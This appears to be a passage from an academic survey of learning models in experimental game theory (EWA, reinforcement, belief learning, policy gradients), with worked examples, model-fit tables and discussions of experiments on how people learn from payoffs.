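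The player no longer needs separate counts of the opponent's actions. She needs only the old score, the total count and $u(k,h_t)$, which is her realised payoff if she chose $k$ and her forgone payoff if she did not. In round 3 of the example, the total count was 4 and the scores were 0.5 for Up and 0.25 for Down. Up earned 0, so its score became $(4 \times 0.5 + 0)/5 = 0.4$. Down would have earned 0.5, so its score became $(4 \times 0.25 + 0.5)/5 = 0.3$. Both scores match the table.

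The formula is also equivalent to moving each score towards the new payoff by a step of $1/N(t)$. Belief learning is therefore Sarin and Vahid's payoff assessment, except that the step size depends on experience and the player updates every action's score instead of only the chosen one's. So an experimenter can't tell from choices in a fixed game whether a player has beliefs about her opponent or just credits her actions with what they would have earned. Changing the payoff table halfway through would help tell these apart, because a player with beliefs could apply them to the new payoffs at once, while a player with only scores would have to learn again.

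### Experience-weighted attraction

If the two kinds of learning differ mainly in how they treat forgone payoffs, a model can include both by giving forgone payoffs a weight between 0 and 1. Camerer and Ho (1999) proposed such a model in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games*. Its scores are called attractions, and the player usually chooses among them by the logit rule. After each round, she updates a measure of experience $N$ and then the attraction $A_k$ of every action:

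$$N(t) = \rho N(t-1) + 1,$$

$$A_k(t) = \frac{\varphi N(t-1)\,A_k(t-1) + w_k\,u(k,h_t)}{N(t)}.$$

The weight $w_k$ is 1 for the action she chose and $\delta$ for every other action. At $\delta = 0.5$, a forgone dollar strengthens an action half as much as an earned one.

The decay parameter $\varphi$ is the share of an old attraction that survives each round. A low value may mean the player forgets, or that she discards old information because she thinks her opponent is changing. (Roth and Erev used the same letter for the share that is lost.)

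The experience discount $\rho$ does the same to $N$ and controls how far apart the attractions can grow. Suppose one action always pays 1, another always pays 0, $\delta$ is 1, $\varphi$ is 0.9 and the precision is 1. If $\rho = 0$, payoffs accumulate and the gap between the attractions approaches 10, so the player eventually chooses the better action almost every time. If $\rho = 0.9$, each attraction is a weighted average of payoffs and the gap approaches 1, so the player eventually chooses the better action only 73% of the time.

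The starting value $N(0)$ determines how many rounds of evidence a player's initial attractions are worth. If $N$ starts below $1/(1-\rho)$, it rises towards that level, so each new payoff counts for less than the one before and learning slows with experience, consistent with the power law of practice.

Particular values of these parameters give the older models:

- **Cumulative reinforcement** ($\delta = 0$, $\rho = 0$). If $N$ starts at 1 it stays there. The chosen action's attraction becomes $\varphi A_k + u$ and every other attraction becomes $\varphi A_k$. This is a running total with forgetting.
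- **Average reinforcement** ($\delta = 0$, $\rho = \varphi$). For $\varphi$ below 1, $N$ settles at $1/(1-\varphi)$, after which the chosen action's attraction becomes $\varphi A_k + (1-\varphi)u$ and every other attraction becomes $\varphi A_k$.
- **Weighted fictitious play** ($\delta = 1$, $\rho = \varphi$). The updating rule is then the one derived above for expected payoffs.

Average reinforcement is close to payoff assessment. Both update the chosen action's attraction in the same way, but average reinforcement also moves the attractions of the other actions towards zero, as though they had been tried and had yielded a payoff of zero, while payoff assessment leaves them unchanged. The match with fictitious play also requires starting attractions that some belief could justify. Row couldn't start with 1 for Up and 0.5 for Down, because 1 for Up would require Row to be certain that Column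 will play Left, and 0.5 for Down would require Row to be certain that he will play Right.

If $\rho = \varphi = 1$ and Row has the same starting point as in the table, her final probability of playing Up depends on $\delta$. It is again 0.500 with $\delta = 1$, but 0.552 with $\delta = 0.5$ and 0.603 with $\delta = 0$. The whole difference comes from round 3, the only round in which she missed a positive payoff.

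### The first estimates

Camerer and Ho tested EWA on data from Mookherjee and Sopher's constant-sum games, a beauty contest, and a median-action game. In the median-action game, each player in a group picks a number and earns more the closer it is to the group's median and the higher that median is, so the group does best if everyone picks the same high number. Camerer and Ho found the parameter values that made the observed choices in part of the data most probable, then used those values to predict the choices in the rest.

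The estimates of $\delta$ were generally around 0.5 and those of $\varphi$ between about 0.8 and 1, while $\rho$ ranged from 0 to $\varphi$. Statistical tests generally rejected both reinforcement and belief learning in favour of the combined model, although belief learning did better in some of the constant-sum games. In a working paper of the same title, Camerer and Ho (1997) reported that reinforcement often fitted the first part of the data better than belief learning but predicted the held-out part less well. Yechiam and Busemeyer's fading total showed a similar weakness when people moved to a new task.

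An estimated $\delta$ of 0.5 could come from players who each give forgone payoffs half weight, or from a mixture of players who ignore them and players who give them full weight. Zhu and colleagues fitted EWA separately to each of 30 young adults and 29 older adults (mean age 64) playing the patent race. The average $\delta$ was 0.48 for the young players and 0.28 for the older ones. About half of the older players seemed to learn entirely from realised payoffs, while the rest had $\delta$ values distributed much like those of the young players.

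Researchers went on to estimate EWA on about 40 data sets. Camerer, Ho and Chong report that it often predicted better than either of its parents, except in games with only mixed equilibria, where reinforcement did equally well. They also plotted estimates from 20 games. If one of the older theories were right, the points should have gathered at the parameter values that define it. Instead they were scattered widely, although many of the games with mixed equilibria lay near average reinforcement, with a low $\delta$. (Unmodelled differences between players can also push $\delta$ down in these games.)

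### Is the model too flexible?

This scatter strengthens the objection that EWA, with five parameters (counting the precision and $N(0)$), can fit many patterns without explaining any of them. Camerer and Ho's tests on held-out data partly address this objection, since parameters that merely fit noise should make predictions worse. But if the model needs different values for each game, we still can't use it to predict what will happen in a game that nobody has played.

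Ho, Camerer and Chong (2007) responded with *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games*, which leaves only the precision to estimate. They set $N(0)$ to 1 and $\rho$ equal to $\varphi$, and replaced $\varphi$ and $\delta$ with formulas that use each player's own experience. The decay parameter depends on how surprising the opponent's recent play is:

$$\varphi(t) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_h \big(b_h(t) - r_h(t)\big)^2,$$

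where $b_h$ is the share of all rounds so far in which the opponent chose $h$ and $r_h$ is the share of recent rounds. "Recent" means the last round in games with a pure equilibrium. In games with only mixed equilibria, where some variation is normal, it means the last $W$ rounds, where $W$ is the number of actions played in equilibrium. An opponent who never changes gives $\varphi = 1$, so the player keeps everything she has learned. If he makes the same choice nine times and then a new one, $\varphi$ drops to $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^2 + 0.9^2) = 0.19$, and she discards most of it. Row, with $W = 2$, would have a $\varphi$ of 0.89 after round 3 and 0.94 after round 4.

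The weight on a forgone payoff is zero if that payoff is lower than the realised one. Otherwise the weight is 1 in games with a pure equilibrium and $1/W$ in games with only mixed equilibria. While a player is making mistakes, actions that would have earned more get credit, and she learns much as in weighted fictitious play. Once she has found the best reply, every other action would have earned less and gets no credit, so she learns by average reinforcement.

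Calling this a one-parameter model is somewhat generous, because its formulas contain many design choices. For example, an early version divided the weight on forgone payoffs by $W$, partly because this matched the low estimates of $\delta$ in games with mixed equilibria. The researcher also has to solve for the equilibrium to find $W$, which is odd for a theory of how people learn without knowing the equilibrium.

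Camerer, Ho and Chong used seven games to test that early version, in which $\delta$ was $\varphi(t)/W$ and another formula set $\rho$. For each game, they estimated the parameters from 70% of the players and predicted every choice of the other 30%, using each player's history up to that round. The table converts their log likelihoods into the typical (geometric mean) probability, in per cent, that each model gave to the action a player chose. The reinforcement model is the one that Erev and colleagues had adjusted for payoff variability.

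| Game | Self-tuning EWA | EWA | Weighted fictitious play | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental divide | 22.5 | 23.2 | 16.6 | 17.1 |
| Median action | 52.2 | 59.5 | 55.2 | 51.9 |
| Beauty contest | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Price matching | 6.2 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Constant-sum, mixed equilibrium | 23.7 | 23.6 | 23.1 | 23.5 |
| Patent race | 34.0 | 34.4 | 27.4 | 34.7 |
| Choice between two markets | 55.4 | 55.4 | 52.9 | 56.0 |
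| **All seven, common parameters** | **23.1** | **21.9** | **18.3** | **14.2** |

In the constant-sum games the four models are practically tied. Erev and Roth compared reinforcement with fictitious play on twelve games of this kind, which may be why their comparison was so close. The differences are larger in other games. Reinforcement does badly in the beauty contest and price matching, where players must notice what they could have earned, but it easily beats belief learning in the patent race.

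Self-tuning EWA is the most accurate model in the last row, where Camerer, Ho and Chong used the same parameters for all seven games, except for the precision, which they let differ between games. Precision is self-tuning EWA's only free parameter, so the restriction reduced the accuracy of the other models but not of self-tuning EWA.

### Where belief learning goes wrong

The continental divide game shows why giving full weight to forgone payoffs can be a mistake. Seven players each pick a number from 1 to 14, and their earnings depend on their own number and the group's median. In one pure equilibrium everyone picks 3 and earns 60 cents, and in the other everyone picks 12 and earns 112 cents. All five groups that started with a median below 7 ended up near 3, and all five that started above 7 ended up near 12. Choices were more tightly clustered around 12 than around 3.

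Belief learning can't explain the difference in clustering. At either equilibrium, a player loses 2 cents by picking a number one away from the median and 8 cents by picking a number two away. Logit choice depends only on differences in expected payoffs, so belief learning predicts the same spread of choices at both equilibria.

If forgone payoffs count for half, a player at 3 compares her 60 cents with $0.5 \times 58 = 29$ for the next number, a gap of 31. A player at 12 compares 112 with $0.5 \times 110 = 55$, a gap of 57, so she sticks to her number more firmly. Camerer, Ho and Chong first subtract the lowest payoff in the table from all the others, which reduces the difference between the two gaps but doesn't remove it.

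A drawback of this explanation is that its predictions depend on the level of payoffs. When $\delta$ is below 1, adding the same amount to every payoff favours whichever action the player has just chosen. Subtracting the lowest payoff from every payoff removes this dependence, but requires assuming that players treat the worst possible outcome as zero. Erev and Roth's one-parameter model made the same assumption, and the guessing experiments with losses contradicted it.

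In the price-matching game, two players each name a price between 80 and 200. Both earn the lower price, and the player who named it also takes a bonus from the other. The best reply is to undercut the other player slightly, so belief learning predicts many prices just above 80 in the later rounds. With a bonus of 50, however, real players moved to exactly 80. Giving forgone payoffs only partial weight helps explain this too. A player who named 80 against a higher price could have earned more by naming a price just below her opponent's, but she gives that missed gain less weight than the money she received.

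### New data and players who think ahead

Some readers suspected that Camerer, Ho and Chong had searched through formulas until they found some that suited their seven games. In reply, the three announced at conferences in 2001 that they would analyse any data people sent them by the end of the year. They received three samples and, when they wrote the chapter, had analysed one, from a beauty contest by Martin Kocher and Matthias Sutter. EWA and belief learning tied for best, each giving the chosen number a typical probability of 3.1%, compared with 2.1% for self-tuning EWA and 1.4% for reinforcement. The invitation was a fair way to meet the criticism, but the result is weak support because the held-out sample had only 80 choices, the game was of a kind already among the seven, and the simpler belief model beat the self-tuning one.

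All of these models also assume that players rely only on past play. A belief learner estimates her opponent's habits but never considers that he is learning too. This puts her at a disadvantage in a beauty contest, because a number that would have won the last round is usually too high for the next. Camerer, Ho and Chong therefore added "sophisticated" players, who use EWA to forecast what the learners will do and then respond to that forecast.

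They estimated that 24% of people playing the beauty contest for the first time were sophisticated, and 77% of those who had already played ten rounds with a different fraction of the average. Adding sophisticated players to the model raised the log likelihood for held-out first-timers only from −992 to −968, but for experienced players from −925 to −710. It also changed the other estimates, including $\varphi$ among first-timers, which rose from 0 to 0.44. The ordinary model's estimate of 0 had implied a complete lack of memory because the model did not account for some players' thinking ahead.

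## Do probabilities or scores carry the memory of past rewards?

Players in every version of EWA keep scores, whereas players in Bush and Mosteller's model and in Cross's retain only their current choice probabilities. It is hard to tell whether people retain more than that. The two kinds of model are closely related, and some models with scores have no more memory than Cross's rule.

### How close the models are

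Take Roth and Erev's basic model, with propensities that add up to $Q$. Suppose the player chooses an action that had probability $p$ and earns $u$. Its propensity rises from $pQ$ to $pQ+u$ and the total rises to $Q+u$, so under the ratio rule its probability changes by

$$\frac{pQ+u}{Q+u} - p = \frac{u(1-p)}{Q+u}.$$

Every other action's probability shrinks by the factor $Q/(Q+u)$. The update is Cross's rule with $1/(Q+u)$ in place of the fixed step size $\theta$. Suppose a player chooses an action that had probability 0.5 and earns 1. Under Cross's rule with $\theta = 0.2$, that probability always rises to 0.6. Under Roth and Erev's rule, it rises to 0.667 if her propensities add up to 2, but only to 0.505 if they add up to 100. If they add up to 4, as Row's did after her four rounds, both rules give 0.6.

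A player's propensities therefore give the same information as their total and her choice probabilities. The total doesn't affect her next choice, only how much the next payoff will change her probabilities. The two models therefore differ only in whether each payoff changes her probabilities less as her earnings accumulate.

Forgetting removes most of that difference too. Suppose every round pays 0.5 and each propensity loses 10% of its value at the end of the round. The total settles at 4.5 before each payoff and 5 just after it, so the step size settles at 1/5. After a few dozen rounds, such a player is a Cross player with $\theta = 0.2$. More generally, the step size settles near the forgetting rate divided by the average payoff. The one remaining trace of the scores appears when payoffs change. If the experimenter doubled all payoffs, a Cross player would permanently take steps twice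 as large, while the steps of a player with fading propensities would grow at first and then return to their old size as the total rose to match the new payoffs.

### Scores without extra memory

With the logit rule, running totals need no memory beyond the probabilities at all. Adding $u$ to the chosen action's score multiplies its odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{\lambda u}$, whatever the scores were before. The new probability is

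$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{\lambda u}}{1-p+p\,e^{\lambda u}},$$

which depends only on the old probability and the payoff. With $\lambda = 0.405$, a payoff of 1 multiplies the odds by 1.5 and takes a player from 0.5 to 0.6, in round 1 or in round 300. We could describe her as keeping a score for each action or as keeping only her probabilities, and no choice she ever makes would favour one description over the other. Psychologists had a rule of this multiplicative kind in Luce's beta model, a rival to the linear model in the 1950s.

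Forgetting makes no difference here, because if all scores shrink in the same proportion, so do the gaps between them, and logit probabilities depend only on the gaps. In payoff assessment, however, we need to know the estimates themselves and not just the gaps between them, because a payoff of 0.5 raises an estimate of 0.2 but lowers an estimate of 0.8. The table lists what a player must remember in each model besides her current probabilities.

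| Model | Choice rule | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Cross's rule, with or without a fixed aspiration level | None needed | Nothing |
| Cross's rule with a moving aspiration level | None needed | The aspiration level |
| Running total, with or without forgetting | Ratio | The sum of the scores |
| Running total, with or without forgetting | Logit | Nothing |
| Payoff assessment with a fixed step size | Logit | The general level of the estimates |
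| Weighted fictitious play | Logit | The amount of experience, until it levels off |

The usual division into models with and without scores is therefore a poor guide to what experiments can show, which is whether behaviour depends on anything in the third column.

### Logit scores and the replicator dynamics

Two models with the same amount of memory can still push a player in different directions. Cross's rule follows the replicator dynamics on average when steps are small. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014), in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, start from a score model that does so as well. Their players add up what every action would have earned, chosen or not, and choose by the logit rule. If the score of action $k$ grows at the rate $U_k$, its expected payoff, then the logarithm of its probability grows at the rate $\lambda(U_k - \bar U)$, which gives

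$$\frac{dp_k}{dt} = \lambda p_k\,(U_k - \bar U).$$

A player who sees only her realised payoffs can't keep such scores. She credits action $k$ only in the rounds when she chooses it, so its score grows at the average rate $p_kU_k$ instead of $U_k$. With two actions that pay $U$ and $D$, and with $p$ the probability of the first, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \lambda p(1-p)\,\big[pU - (1-p)D\big].$$

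This is no longer the replicator equation. Suppose Up always pays 0.4 and Down always pays 0.5. Under Cross's rule, the player drifts towards Down from any starting point. Under the logit rule with running totals, she drifts towards Up, the worse action, whenever she already chooses it more than 5/9 of the time. She could correct for this by dividing each payoff by the probability of choosing that action, but the payoff from an action she tries once in a hundred rounds would then be multiplied by 100.

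A single round could also distinguish the two rules. With the step sizes used above, both rules raise an action's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 after a payoff of 1. But if the player earns 1 from an action she chooses a tenth of the time, Cross's rule raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.28, while the logit rule raises it only to 0.14.

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm also describe choice rules for which scores are indispensable. They derive the logit rule by having a player maximise her expected score minus a penalty for concentrating on few actions, and then try other penalties. With two actions and a quadratic penalty, the probability of Up is one half plus half of Up's lead in score, up to a maximum of 1. A player for whom Up leads by 1 and a player for whom it leads by 10 therefore both choose Up every time. If Down then outperforms Up by a total of 1, the first player goes back to choosing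 each action half the time, while the second still always chooses Up. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm note that an observer who knows only the probabilities in such a model cannot always predict when they will change. These players must see their forgone payoffs, because otherwise the score of an abandoned action could never rise.

### Observations that could separate the models

The obvious difference to test for is whether learning slows with experience, and changing the game would reveal it. If experienced players have propensities of 50 for both Up and Down, and beginners have propensities of 1 for both, all of them choose Up half the time. The experimenter then makes Up pay 1 and Down pay nothing. Under Roth and Erev's basic rule, ignoring chance variation, beginners should be choosing Up 75% of the time after about 3 rounds, but experienced players only after about 155. Under Cross's rule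 with $\theta = 0.2$, both groups should reach 75% in 5 or 6 rounds.

A slow response from the experienced group would count against Cross's rule as he wrote it, but it wouldn't establish that people keep scores, because a probability model whose step size falls from round to round also predicts a slow response. An experimenter could distinguish running totals from a falling step size by giving two groups the same number of practice rounds at different rates of pay, since running totals slow a player's learning as earnings accumulate rather than as rounds pass. Some score models, such as payoff assessment with a fixed step size, don't predict slowing.

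Cross's rule and the basic running total both assume that any positive payoff makes people more likely to repeat an action. If a small positive payoff makes them less likely to repeat it, that contradicts both models, but adding an aspiration level to the probability model easily accounts for it. It would be more telling if the same payoff encouraged one action and discouraged another. Suppose Up has usually paid 0.8 and Down 0.3, and now each pays 0.5. If people keep separate estimates for the two actions, 0.5 will discourage Up and encourage Down. If they have a single aspiration level, 0.5 will encourage both actions, discourage both or have no effect on either.

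The most direct test of whether probabilities are all that a player remembers would compare people who have the same probabilities but different histories. Suppose two players each choose Up half the time, but one expects 0.2 from each action and the other expects 0.8. Each then earns 0.5 from Up. In a model that keeps a score for each action, with a step size of 0.2 and a precision of 5, the probability of Up rises to 0.57 for the first player and falls to 0.43 for the second. A model that remembers only the probabilities cannot produce this difference, but one that also has a moving aspiration level can. The result would therefore show that people remember something besides their probabilities, but not that they keep a score for each action.

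Choice probabilities are hard to measure in practice. An experimenter has to estimate them from many choices by one person, whose probability may change along the way, or from one choice by each of many people, who may differ. The players at the start of this section move from 0.5 to either 0.667 or 0.505, depending on the total of their propensities. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference from a single choice per person, at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter would need about 140 people in each group. Most experiments in this literature are much smaller, which helps explain why researchers have usually fitted whole models to whole sequences of choices and compared how well they fit.

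### Coordinating in the dark

One early comparison of this kind used a coordination experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin (2007), in *Selection dynamics and adaptive behavior without much information*, which circulated as a manuscript from 1996. As Chen and Khoroshilov describe it, groups of five played the same game for between 40 and 75 rounds. Each player chose a whole number from 0 to 100 and then learned only her own payoff. She knew neither the payoff function nor what the others had chosen. If we divide the numbers by 100, so that $e$ is her choice and $M$ the median choice in her group, she earned

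$$0.5 - \big|\,e - \omega M(1-M)\,\big|,$$

where $\omega$ was 2.44, 2.47, 3.85 or 3.87, depending on the group.

The best choice against a median of $M$ is thus $\omega M(1-M)$. This equals the median itself at two equilibria, 0 and $1 - 1/\omega$. The second is 0.59 for the lowest value of $\omega$ and 0.74 for the highest. Everyone earns the maximum of 0.5 at either equilibrium. But if the median is slightly above 0, the best choice is more than twice as high, so play tends to move away from 0. People who always gave the best reply to the last median would settle at the higher equilibrium if $\omega$ were 2.44 or 2.47, but their choices would generally keep fluctuating if it were 3.85 or 3.87.

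First-round choices looked like random draws from the whole range. The median then always moved to the higher equilibrium, for all four values of $\omega$, and much faster than Cross's rule predicts. A rough calculation shows why Cross's rule is too slow. If we add 0.5 to every payoff so that none is negative, and the rest of the group has already settled at 0.59, a player who chooses at random earns 0.74 on average, while the best number earns 1. By the replicator formula, with $\theta = 0.1$, the best number's probability grows by at most 2.6% per round, so it takes more than 150 rounds to rise from 1/101 to one half. A much larger step size would create a different problem. With $\theta = 0.5$, if a player's first number earned an average payoff, its probability would jump from 1% to nearly 38%.

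Sarin and Vahid (2001), in *Strategy Similarity and Coordination*, explained the speed by adding similarity between actions to payoff assessment. When a player learns the payoff from choosing 50, she also adjusts her estimates for nearby numbers, with smaller adjustments for those further away. Their simulated players reached the same equilibrium as the real ones in roughly the same number of rounds. In almost every round, the journal version (Sarin and Vahid, 2004) found no statistically significant difference between the model's distribution of payoffs and the observed one. Chen and Khoroshilov report that an earlier version from 1997 also included Cross's rule, which did not match the data in this way.

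The models being compared differ in several assumptions at once. Payoff assessment replaces probabilities with scores, but it also lets a disappointing payoff lower an action's score, and Sarin and Vahid's version applies what is learned from each payoff to neighbouring numbers as well. With 101 actions and at most 75 rounds, that last assumption alone could matter a great deal.

Chen and Khoroshilov's own analysis helps to sort this out, because they fitted three models to the coordination data both with and without similarity. In the versions with similarity, a neighbour one step away received 5/6 of the update, a neighbour two steps away 4/6, and so on down to nothing at six steps. The table gives the MSD averaged over the eight groups they held out for testing.

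| Model | Without similarity | With similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff assessment | 0.933 | 0.915 |
| Simplified EWA | 0.968 | 0.951 |
| Running total with logit choice | 0.986 | 0.977 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.990 | 0.990 |

Similarity improved every model for every group. But payoff assessment without similarity still did better than either of the other models with it, so similarity can't be the main reason for payoff assessment's lead. All the scores are close to the score for random guessing because it is hard to predict one number out of 101. A score of 0.915 corresponds to giving the chosen number a probability of about 5% in every round, and 0.977 to under 2%.

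The best-fitting running-total model had no forgetting, so with logit choice its current probabilities hold all its memory of past rewards. Payoff assessment, which must remember more than its current probabilities, outperformed it in every group. At the estimated precision of 1, the largest possible payoff multiplies a number's odds by only 1.65, which raises a probability of 1% to 1.6%, so the running-total model learns very slowly.

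But another assumption may explain much of this success. Chen and Khoroshilov started every estimate at 0.5, which is also the highest payoff the game allows. A simulated player using payoff assessment therefore lowers her estimate for nearly every number she tries and moves on to untried numbers, whose estimates are still 0.5. This makes her search the range efficiently. The starting value has no such effect in the running-total model, because adding a constant to all scores leaves logit probabilities unchanged. The real players may well have searched this way, but a model that updates probabilities directly and has a high aspiration level would also push them away from numbers that pay less than that level.

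### Cooperation among four players

Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, fitted one version each of the Bush-Mosteller and Roth-Erev models to the same choices. In their experiment, 200 undergraduates at Hokkaido University played two games in groups of four, for 20 rounds each. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player received 25 yen per round and could give up 15 yen so that the other three received 10 yen each. In the public goods game, each player chose how much of her 25 yen to put into a pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Half the students kept the same partners and half changed partners every round. Everyone could see what the current members of their group had done and earned in the previous round.

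The Bush-Mosteller model moved the probability of cooperating up or down according to whether the last payoff exceeded an aspiration level. The Roth-Erev model kept a score for each action, and all scores faded over time. The table shows how well both models fitted 1,900 decisions in each condition. A higher log likelihood means a better fit. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a penalty for each parameter, and lower values are better.

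| Game and partners | Bush-Mosteller, log likelihood | Roth-Erev, log likelihood | Bush-Mosteller, AIC | Roth-Erev, AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, fixed | −947.7 | −947.4 | 1,901.3 | 1,898.8 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, changing | −757.8 | −803.4 | 1,521.5 | 1,610.7 |
| Public goods, fixed | −405.0 | −369.3 | 820.0 | 744.6 |
| Public goods, changing | 114.0 | 114.0 | −217.9 | −222.1 |

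The AIC favors Roth-Erev in three of the four conditions, but in two of these (the first and last rows) the models fit almost equally well, and Roth-Erev comes out ahead only because it has fewer parameters. Each model clearly wins one of the other two conditions. Even the largest gap in the prisoner's dilemma is modest in practical terms. With changing partners, the Bush-Mosteller model gave the action a player chose a typical probability of 67%, and the Roth-Erev model gave it 66%.

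The Bush-Mosteller model may also have won with changing partners partly because of how it started. Horita and colleagues estimated its initial probability of cooperating from the data, whereas the Roth-Erev model started with equal scores and therefore a probability of one half. In the public goods game, the Bush-Mosteller model needed another parameter, a threshold above which a contribution counted as cooperative, while the Roth-Erev model kept a separate score for each of the 26 possible contributions.

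The fading scores begin at zero, where the ratio rule would be undefined, and Horita and colleagues turned them into probabilities with a precision parameter, as in the logit rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, both models then predict the next probability from the current one and the last payoff alone. They differ in the formula for updating the probability, not in whether the player remembers scores.

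In all four conditions of this study, the estimated aspiration level was below the smallest amount a player could earn, so every payoff reinforced the action that produced it, as in Cross's original rule. This could be evidence that discomfort plays no part, but the same estimate would also appear if people simply tended to repeat themselves. With fixed partners in the public goods game, a rule based on the player's own last contribution and those of her partners, with no learning from payoffs, had a lower AIC (715.0) than either learning model.

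### Pushing against a handle

The disagreement about scores corresponds to the choice in computer science between value-based methods, such as Q-learning, and policy gradient methods. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, usually at random with certain probabilities. A policy gradient method adjusts these probabilities directly, in the direction that recent rewards indicate, without estimating what any action is worth. With two actions, if the chosen action had probability $p$ and earned $R$, the simplest version raises $p$ by $\gamma R/p$, where $\gamma$ is a step size. Multiplying this increase by $p(1-p)$ gives Cross's rule.

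Lindig-León, Schmid and Braun (2021), in *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs*, compared the two methods in games where two players sat side by side and each pushed a handle forwards to reach a bar. A simulated spring resisted the movement, and its stiffness depended on how far left or right both players had moved. The players wanted to feel as little force as possible, but each felt only her own, and nobody told them how the forces arose. When each player was at the far left or far right, the forces matched the payoffs of an ordinary game with two actions per player. Sixteen people played two kinds of matching pennies, and data for a prisoner's dilemma came from sixteen others in an earlier study. Each pair played 20 blocks of 40 rounds, and players had to relearn the link between positions and forces because it changed from block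 to block.

When Lindig-León and colleagues classified each position as left or right, Q-learning and the policy gradient explained the choices equally well. This result is discouraging because the games in this literature usually have two actions.

They could tell the models apart only by using the exact positions. In the prisoner's dilemma, people's positions clustered around the equilibrium corner and gradually thinned out away from it, while the policy gradient model's positions were concentrated along the edges. In symmetric matching pennies, people mostly stayed near the middle, while the policy gradient model's positions were spread evenly, with many at the extremes. People also tended to repeat their last position, which Q-learning reproduced much better than the policy gradient model did. The best model in all three games was Q-learning with an "intrinsic cost", a deduction from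 the reward equal to half the distance between the player's current and previous positions.

The evidence against the policy gradient model depends partly on the curves chosen for each model, so it does not show that people learn values and not policies. To handle a continuous range of positions, Lindig-León and colleagues gave the Q-learning model a set of bell-shaped curves, with a weight for each, and gave the policy gradient model a single curve with two adjustable parameters. Only the set of bell curves can easily describe someone who favours several separate positions. The policy gradient model also started with all positions equally likely, and from there the reward pulls it most strongly towards the extremes. Lindig-León and colleagues acknowledge that a starting curve that gives the extremes no probability would trivially avoid this problem.

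The intrinsic cost also had a large effect. Without it, the fitted Q-learning model hardly learned in the prisoner's dilemma. Its average position stayed flat over the 40 rounds, while the players' average rose from 0.5 to about 0.7 and the policy gradient model's followed. Both models also had step sizes that shrank from round to round, so comparing them cannot show whether learning slows because scores accumulate.

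### Changing one assumption at a time

None of these studies isolated the effect of storing memory in probabilities rather than scores. The comparisons between kinds of memory also changed the formula for the step, the treatment of disappointing payoffs, the starting point or the choice rule. Some studies did isolate other assumptions. Chen and Khoroshilov switched similarity on and off while leaving the rest of each model alone, and Lindig-León and colleagues did the same with the intrinsic cost.

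The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from experiments in which people had no opponent. Yechiam and Busemeyer compared the delta rule with the fading total, using logit choice for both. In both models, the chosen button's score keeps a fixed share of its old value and gains a fixed multiple of the payoff. The multiples differ, but the precision parameter can make up for that. The models disagree only about the button the person didn't choose, whose score fades under the fading total and stays the same under the delta rule. Her current probabilities contain everything she needs to remember about past rewards if both scores fade together, but not if only the chosen button's score changes.

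The delta rule's better predictions in new tasks are more persuasive than the fading total's better fit within a task, which may reflect habit. They suggest that people remember what an option was worth even while they are not choosing it, which a choice-probability model cannot express. But the value of each button in a fixed pair is much more stable than the value of a move against an opponent who is also learning.

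Brain imaging could in principle detect a quantity that choices don't reveal. If people learn values, activity related to learning should rise with the payoff and fall with what they expected from the option they chose. Many studies have found signals like this in the striatum, a deep region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. These signals don't settle whether people learn values or adjust choice probabilities directly, because a probability model with a moving aspiration level also uses the gap between a payoff and an expectation. Computer scientists call this an actor-critic method. The "critic" estimates how much reward to expect, and the "actor" uses the gap to adjust the choice probabilities.

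Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw (2011) used brain scans to address this ambiguity in *Signals in Human Striatum Are Appropriate for Policy Update Rather than Value Prediction*. People chose repeatedly between two options and saw what both had paid. Someone who keeps a separate value for each option should compare each payoff with her expectation for that option, while someone who adjusts a relative preference needs only to compare the two payoffs with each other. Activity in the striatum rose with the reward people received and fell with the reward they missed, but did not vary with what they had expected, which matches an adjustment of preferences. This is the most direct evidence that people change probabilities without estimating values, though it comes from individual choices rather than games, and a player who sees both payoffs after each choice hardly needs to remember what each option is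 worth.

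## Do players learn from payoffs they did not receive and from their opponents' choices?

The brain activity that Li and Daw recorded depended on missed rewards as well as received ones. In games, belief learning differs from reinforcement learning in that it uses forgone payoffs. Hopkins (2002), in *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games*, showed that the two kinds of player still often come to behave the same way, and that the main difference to look for is how fast they do so.

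### The same direction at different speeds

Suppose a player has two actions that earn $U_1$ and $U_2$ on average against her opponent's current behaviour, and let $p$ be the probability that she chooses the first. With Roth and Erev's running totals, the expected change in $p$ is the replicator expression divided by $Q$, the sum of her propensities:

$$E[\Delta p] \approx \frac{1}{Q}\,p(1-p)(U_1-U_2).$$

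In stochastic fictitious play, the score of each action is the average of what it would have earned in the $t$ rounds so far. The next round moves the gap between the two scores, on average, by $1/(t+1)$ of the way towards $U_1-U_2$. Under the logit rule, $\lambda$ times that gap equals the logarithm of the odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and a small change in this logarithm changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. Putting these together gives

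$$E[\Delta p] \approx \frac{\lambda}{t+1}\left[p(1-p)(U_1-U_2) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is the replicator expression again. The second pushes $p$ towards one half, because the logit rule always leaves some randomness in her choices. Experimentation has a similar effect on a reinforcement learner, because it reinforces each action with a share of the other's payoff.

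The two formulas match, but the factor $p$ has a different source in each. Under the ratio rule, it arises because a reinforcement learner gets news about an action only when she chooses it. In belief learning, a player gets news about every action in every round, and the factor comes from the logit rule.

Hopkins also showed that if a mixed equilibrium is locally stable under stochastic fictitious play, meaning that players who start near it return to it, then it is also locally stable under reinforcement with experimentation. Row and Column circled their equilibrium forever when they used Cross's rule with tiny steps, but they would spiral in towards it under either of these models.

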